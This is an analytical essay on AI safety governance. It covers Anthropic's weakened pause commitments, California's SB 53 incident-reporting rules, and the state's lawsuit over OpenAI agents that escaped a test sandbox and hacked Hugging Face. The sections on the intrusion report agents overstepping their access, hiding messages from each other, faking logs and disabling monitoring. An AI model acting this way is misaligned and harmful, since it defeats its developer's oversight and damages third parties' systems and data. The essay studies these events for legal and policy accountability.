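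The most important edits changed the definition of "highly capable", which determines when both promises to delay apply and when outside review is compulsory. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, it means that models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic wants the definition to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says has been difficult to define. That seems fair, but Anthropic can postpone several duties at once by changing this one definition.

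### The case for the change and the case against it

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also said that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some of the security it might eventually need was "currently not possible" for any company, according to a report it cited from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

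Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a separate defence of it in a personal capacity, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, but he acknowledged that it had been easy to get a different impression. Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could have triggered a very expensive safeguard or even a pause.

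The critics' main complaint is about trust. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. In a second post, he argued that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so readers have to rely on trust. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to, unlike its vaguer promises. This is one person's recollection, but it is evidence that the misunderstanding did not come only from careless readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said in a remark quoted in the discussion of Zvi's first post that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

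Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic admits in a report that the risk is too high. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. They value the Risk Reports, especially for models used only inside the company, but object that Anthropic still largely grades "its own homework".

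Williams and Freund's preference for honesty is convincing, but Anthropic could have been honest about the pause and still promised more. They themselves suggest a minimum budget for the roadmap's safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither would require competitors to cooperate.

### Whether an open retreat is non-compliance

Anthropic did not break its promise to pause by withdrawing it. The promise applied only if Anthropic lacked the safeguards a model needed, and Anthropic said it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind less careful competitors. It also did not hide the change, since it published the new policy with reasons on the day the policy took effect.

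The revision also did not violate SB 53. The statute didn't cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic could have made the same change to a framework it did cover, since the law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. In December, two months before the revision, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't abandon such commitments "quietly", but the law does little to stop a company from abandoning them openly.

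The case for non-compliance is stronger under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic signed these, and they rule out going ahead with any model whose risks the company can't keep below its own thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with version 3.0, which lets Anthropic proceed with a model that poses a high absolute risk if it believes the benefits justify this. Anthropic could answer that it may take competitors into account when it sets its thresholds. In any case, it would break the Seoul commitments only by going ahead with such a model, not by announcing that it might.

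Contract law is stricter about announcing in advance that you will break a promise. If a builder who is due to start a job in June tells the customer in March that he won't, the customer can usually treat the contract as broken immediately. But this rule protects someone who bargained for the promise, and Anthropic made its promise to the public.

A deception claim would concern what Anthropic said before February 2026. If Anthropic described its promise to pause as firmer than it was, people may have bought its products or taken jobs there under a false impression. Anthropic could point to the exception it had published in the footnote, but that defence would be weaker if its employees were telling people that the commitment was firm. Openly withdrawing the promise ended any false impression, so treating the withdrawal as the offence would give companies a reason to keep promises on paper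 that they don't intend to honour.

### How many companies weakened their promises

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Of the nine companies it graded, only these four and xAI had published their own safety frameworks.

The institute collected evidence for the index on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first overall with a C+. It also had the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

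The grades are informed opinions more than measurements. The institute relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about promises to pause, so the finding depends on the reviewers' reading of the frameworks. Companies also earn credit for some political positions, such as endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. One of the seven experts founded Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53.

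The finding is easier to check than the grades because the frameworks are public. For OpenAI, a reviewer pointed to a provision in the Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. The version under review dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so OpenAI was not following Anthropic's example. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their promises. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, within two months of the rewrite, but the index contains no evidence that Anthropic's decision influenced either of them.

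## The Hugging Face intrusion and the definition of a reportable incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion. Critics separately accused OpenAI of ignoring a promise in its voluntary Preparedness Framework to stop developing models this dangerous until it had better safeguards.

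### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models were not allowed to use the internet, but they got online and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part.

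Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that about 700 agents, or separately running copies of the models, joined the attack. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face. No published account mentions physical injury.

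Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its role the next day. But in late May, one of its internal teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs should have triggered a faster response, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

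### What SB 53 requires developers to report

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them depend on harm that has already happened.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the July event qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or taking them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
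| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The provision on model weights is the easiest to rule out because, even if the agents had copied a model's weights, nobody was hurt as a result.

The event was closer to a catastrophic risk than the table suggests, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute associates with such a risk. But the statute defines the risk by the size of the harm, and the harm here was far too small. That definition also weakens the argument that the risk materialized as soon as the attack began, whatever the damage.

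Loss of control seems to describe the event well, although SB 53 does not define the term. An OpenAI representative, John Lindsay, told legislators on 10 August that the term has "technical and legal meanings" and that he could not yet classify the incident, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His answer did not affect the reporting duty, because a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Late amendments to the bill added that condition, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion.

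A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline does not cover every imminent risk, because the event must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose a model takes over a hospital's computers and is about to switch off its ventilators. Until someone is hurt, this is a critical safety incident only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes, or has already caused catastrophic property damage.

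The report is short, giving the date, a brief description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about them each year, starting in 2027.

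### The provision on deceiving the developer

The state could most plausibly have required a report under the provision on deception. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deceptive. However, Mission Local reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI let investigate the models' behaviour, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deception of the developer if the agents did it to hide something from OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems.

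The provision does not apply to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A test designed to get a model to lie to its supervisors would clearly be exempt, but a hacking test in which the model unexpectedly lies to them probably isn't. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to defeat security measures and had removed safeguards for that purpose. But it had asked them to attack the software in the test, not the systems that kept them inside it. Some of the earlier misconduct also happened during training, outside any evaluation.

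It is harder to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models this capable could cause serious harm without adequate safeguards. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found that the safeguards on its public products made a model far less likely to attack surrounding systems. The statute doesn't specify how much the risk must increase, or from what baseline. There is a serious argument that OpenAI had to report the intrusion, but a court could reasonably reject it.

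If the provision applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. Its public announcement contained most of what such a report needs, but the statute requires a report to the state. Failing to file one would have mattered little in practice here because OpenAI disclosed the event anyway. It would matter much more if a company said nothing, and KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often that happens.

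### Why the state said the event fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow did not go through the four definitions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, responded by listing the law's thresholds for computing power, company spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception. Bauer-Kahan had also said that loss of control required the same catastrophic harm, although under the statute one injured person is enough.

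Many summaries of the law leave out the deception provision, including KQED's article and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only the other three kinds of incident. Even the briefing paper for the hearing describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all four kinds. A reader of the shorter summaries would think the July event was obviously exempt.

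Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so the state may not have known about the faked logs. The office had not publicly changed its position by 9 September, when Mission Local reported the office spokesperson's view that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every security breach. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception provision did not apply to this breach.

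The outside investigation could not settle the matter either, because METR and Redwood Research examined only 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. This excluded much of what a regulator would want to know about compliance.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the models had not broken out of their test environment, because a testing partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. If her account is right, the deception provision hardly applies. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

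Even if OpenAI had nothing to report, it could still have breached other parts of SB 53, such as the duty to follow its own framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the intrusion, and California has also sued OpenAI. The European Union applies a separate test, for a "serious incident".

### Whether the models had reached the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified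 safeguards and security standards adequate for this level.

Several critics told Nolan in July that the models appeared to meet the criteria. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the internal model looked "awfully like" one that did. Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the criteria supported this view, because the models had worked independently for days and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than those the models used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Wildeford said that if the intrusion did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works.

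The condition about novel strategies fits the event better. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face; they had a test to pass and chose the target and the method themselves. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident showed advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems", which is close to the framework's wording. OpenAI's best counterargument is that individual steps may be new without the overall strategy being new. Politico's account, quoted in the Assembly's briefing paper, describes the techniques as within the reach of most skilled hackers, although the models worked much faster. How "hardened" Hugging Face's systems were is also debatable.

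OpenAI might also argue that hundreds of agents working together achieved something that one model could not, but this defence is weak. The framework calls for testing models with the best available supporting software because an attacker would use it, and an attacker could also run hundreds of copies of a model.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The post gives no rating for the prototype, which did most of the hacking and which OpenAI had earlier described as "even more capable". On 1 September, OpenAI called a different model, Astra, the first it was designating as Critical, which implies that it never rated the prototype Critical.

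OpenAI should have explained this. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and in August it applied the same reasoning to Astra at the Critical level. It is hard to see how OpenAI could rule out Critical for a prototype that had just broken into another company. A Critical rating after the intrusion would have changed little, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the prototype. A rating before July would have mattered more. The framework requires safeguards once a model under development "reaches" the Critical level, so OpenAI could have broken its promise without knowing it.

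The framework could apply to the prototype even though OpenAI never planned to release it. It covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as models under development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. In ambiguous cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

### The pause on Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the intrusion. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

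This was only a partial halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

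Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began and what ended it. If it began only with a formal Critical rating, OpenAI had put stronger safeguards in place by then. If it began on 6 August, OpenAI could argue that it was specifying the new standards as it went and had stopped any work that did not meet them. Read literally, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, but elsewhere it requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule reasonably well. But OpenAI itself decided to resume, and outsiders could not test whether the standards were adequate before training restarted.

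### Proposals to change the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and protect against models that get around internal security. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

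That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without requiring an injury. It would not cover a model that took over OpenAI's own systems and went no further, or one that vandalized a public website without reaching anything confidential. Published accounts of the request focus on monitoring and do not make clear whether OpenAI wanted a new duty to report what the monitoring finds. SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, so extending the law to earlier stages of development would not close the gap unless the legislature also changed the harm requirements.

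Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't afford, though he said the protections might still be necessary. His objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large developers, as many of SB 53's duties do. Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI presented itself as a supporter of SB 53, but he welcomed the proposal because policymakers often overlook the danger from unreleased models.

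Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but that more work remained. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. His claim is plausible because SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, whether or not the developer planned to release the model. It is much less certain that those safeguards would have stopped the intrusion.

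Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review the law requires of the Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Snow told the August hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators to change them if necessary.

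In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the intrusion as an example of the problem it addresses. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of loss of control, and of models that hide their actions from monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion is broader than California's and could exempt the incident its sponsors cited. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

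None of these proposals is known to have become law. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Mission Local's 9 September article reports no amendment to SB 53.

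## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Three months earlier, a state official had told legislators that the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first such suit by an American state. Bonta relied on consumer protection law and public nuisance law, both far older than the AI industry. Neither requires a developer to have a safety policy, but a developer that tells the public it takes certain precautions and then fails to take them may have violated either one.

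### When a broken promise is deceptive

Breaking a promise to the public is not usually illegal in itself, but consumer protection law applies when the promise misled people about a product or the company selling it.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. Under that test, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. It does not have to show that anyone believed a claim.

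Suppose a developer's website says that engineers watch every test of its experimental models around the clock, but nobody watches at weekends. The FTC would have a good case, because the claim is specific, false and about safety. If the rule appeared only in the developer's staff manual, breaking it would not deceive any customers, because they never saw it.

The FTC has applied this test to privacy policies since the late 1990s. In 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz using information from people's Gmail accounts, although its privacy policy promised to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged deception. Google settled in 2011, agreeing not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to undergo outside audits for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. Google also told users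 of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, but it placed the cookies anyway. The FTC alleged that this violated the 2011 order, and in 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle, without admitting liability.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a practice needs to fit only one of those words. An "unlawful" practice violates some other law. Courts have not agreed on a single test for an "unfair" practice, but many weigh its harm against its usefulness. A "fraudulent" practice is one that is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company believed what it said and nobody lost money.

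Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they lost money or property, but the attorney general does not have to show any loss. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had distributed the material so many times. If a court found that OpenAI had given a misleading assurance to 500,000 Californian subscribers, and counted each subscriber as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1.25 billion. SB 53 caps the penalty for any one violation at $1 million.

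The Unfair Competition Law can also apply to what a company says about its own operations. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a man sue over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike had made factual claims about its own business, to an audience that included customers, to protect its sales. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. OpenAI's assurances about how it tests unreleased models are similar because they describe how the company works rather than what its subscribers get.

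### What the state alleges

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business. Bonta makes the factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes them but has not yet proved them. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case had barely begun in early December.

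According to Bonta, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. It assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that it then used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The distinction could matter because ignoring the signs would look reckless, while missing them would look less deliberate but make OpenAI's claims about oversight look less true.

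Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents were later found to have attacked or gained unauthorized access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. He says some agents attacked OpenAI itself and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. He also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

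That number is hard to interpret without dates and descriptions of the incidents. Any incidents before July would show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones would show only that the problem continued. "Lost control" could also describe either an agent that opens a forbidden web page or one that breaks into a health database, which is much more alarming.

Some of the other evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These documents are more relevant to whether a court should order changes now, because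 neither shows what OpenAI knew in July.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta's account is right, the state sued before seeing most of the relevant internal records. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get them, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other.

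Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties and equitable relief. Damages compensate someone for a loss, while civil penalties punish the company and go to the government.

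### Two uses for a broken internal policy

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No general law requires a company to follow its internal policies, so failing to do so isn't a violation by itself. The state could use such a failure to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, or that its conduct was careless.

To prove deception, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. An internal policy can help explain what OpenAI meant by a phrase such as "robust monitoring", and records of a breach can show that staff knew the company wasn't doing that monitoring. But a policy can differ from a public statement, as these invented cases show.

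| Public statement | Internal policy | What staff did | Did the company break its policy? | Was the statement misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We monitor our tests" | Review every alert within one hour | Reviewed every alert within three hours | Yes | Probably not |
| "We monitor our tests constantly" | Review alerts once a week | Reviewed alerts once a week | No | Yes |
| "We review every alert within one hour" | Review every alert within one hour | Left alerts unread for a month | Yes | Yes |

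The company in the second row followed its policy exactly and still deceived the public. Breaking a policy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a deception claim.

Timing could help the state. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. If the company repeated its assurances about secure testing between then and the attack in July, it would struggle to explain why it did not qualify them. Assurances from 2024 are harder to challenge because they may have been accurate at the time.

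The second use doesn't depend on what OpenAI told the public. If its policy required a precaution, someone at the company had recognised the danger and thought the precaution was practical. OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody foresaw the risk or that nothing could be done about it. California courts let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but the rules do not set the legal standard, because they may be stricter or laxer than the law.

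Carelessness matters to both of Bonta's claims, although neither is a negligence claim. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it could help show that OpenAI's practices were "unfair". The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people at once. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a nuisance because they could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance, a remedy called abatement.

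Bonta has tried to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' independence. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). This seems legally right, because the agents have no legal responsibility of their own. But OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have predicted what the agents did.

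### Whether the suit also relies on SB 53

It is unclear whether Bonta is also suing under SB 53. The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of the Civil Code. The opening pages do not mention SB 53, and press accounts mention only those two claims. However, the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, so Bonta could allege a violation of SB 53 under that law without citing SB 53 in the caption.

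The attorney general had good reasons to rely mainly on general law rather than SB 53. To prove under SB 53 that OpenAI violated its framework, the state would have to find a promise in the framework that clearly covered the July tests, and OpenAI wrote the framework in general terms. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, good faith is not a defence to a claim that a practice was likely to deceive.

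OpenAI might argue that this difference is unfair because the legislature decided in 2025 to protect developers who make honest mistakes. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that plaintiffs cannot sue under the Unfair Competition Law over conduct that another statute clearly permits. But SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to its own ban on false statements. It does not permit developers to mislead the public in violation of other laws, and the lack of a duty to report the intrusion does not make it lawful.

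### OpenAI's response and its likely defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem all the leading AI developers have recognised. According to the Associated Press, he added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

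Neither point is a complete legal defence. A company cannot excuse a misleading statement by showing that its competitors had similar problems. The comparison helps more against the charge of carelessness, because OpenAI's precautions may look less unreasonable if no developer could reliably contain such models. The state could answer that a company with no reliable way to contain a model should not have removed its safeguards. OpenAI's recent improvements do not change what happened in July, but they may persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary.

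OpenAI will probably argue that many of its assurances were puffery, meaning claims too vague to be true or false. In 2003 a California appeals court held that a satellite television company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures was puffery, but its promise of 50 channels was a factual claim. By that standard, OpenAI could be held to a statement that it tests models in an environment with no internet access, but not to a statement that it takes safety seriously. "Robust monitoring" is somewhere in between. It has no exact meaning, but it is hard to apply to monitoring that left the company unaware of a two-and-a-half-day attack until after the victim had stopped it. Bonta's phrases "strict control" and "constant oversight" may be paraphrases, and the case will depend on OpenAI's actual words.

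OpenAI had also published some warnings. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published five months before the attack, it acknowledged the limits of its internal monitoring. No one who read that card could reasonably have believed that the monitoring had no gaps. But few customers read system cards, and a caveat in a technical document does not necessarily correct a confident assurance elsewhere.

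A further defence is that internal policies are not promises to the public. This is true, and it would defeat a claim that OpenAI deceived people merely by breaking a policy they had never seen. It is much weaker against the claims Bonta seems to be making, which treat the policies as evidence of something other than a broken promise.

The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. The known victims in July were OpenAI and Hugging Face. A break-in at one company looks more like a private wrong, for which Hugging Face could sue, than an injury to the public. The harm to power grids or hospitals that Bonta warns of has not happened. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they usually require more than a possibility of harm.

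Earlier nuisance cases against large companies support both sides. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much, because its agents were running on its own systems. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. This precedent is useful to Bonta, who also alleges that OpenAI knew of a danger and gave misleading assurances. However, the lead paint was already in many homes and poisoning children, whereas most of the harm Bonta fears is in the future.

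### The agreement of October 2025

Bonta already had a separate agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose, under its nonprofit foundation. California supervises charities, so OpenAI needed Bonta not to object, and it signed a memorandum of understanding in return. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report in Politico, describes the agreement as binding. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

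OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee voluntarily in 2024 and could have abolished it. The agreement requires OpenAI to keep the committee, which can halt the release of a model. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. These are legal obligations to the state, although no AI statute imposed them. A developer can change its framework under SB 53 by publishing a new version with its reasons, but OpenAI needs the other party's consent to change these obligations.

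The intrusion may not have violated this agreement. Most of the hacking came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. If the duty to review "each model" applies only before a release, the committee did not have to review the prototype. If the duty also covers models under development, OpenAI would need to show that the committee examined this one before the July test, or at least reviewed the procedures for such tests. Even then, a committee that met regularly and approved everything might satisfy the wording of the agreement.

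Bonta does not cite the agreement in the caption of the lawsuit, and breaking a contract is not automatically an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The agreement could still matter to the deception claim. For example, if OpenAI had told customers that an independent committee reviewed every model, but the committee had never heard of the prototype, OpenAI's statement would be specific and false.

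Outsiders probably can't enforce the agreement themselves, so anyone worried about the safety commitments would have to persuade Bonta to act. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, asked Bonta in a letter to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance and its adherence to the agreement were enough to prevent conflicts of interest. The coalition was concerned about the nonprofit's independence and the value of its assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, not about model safety.

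### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer and that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

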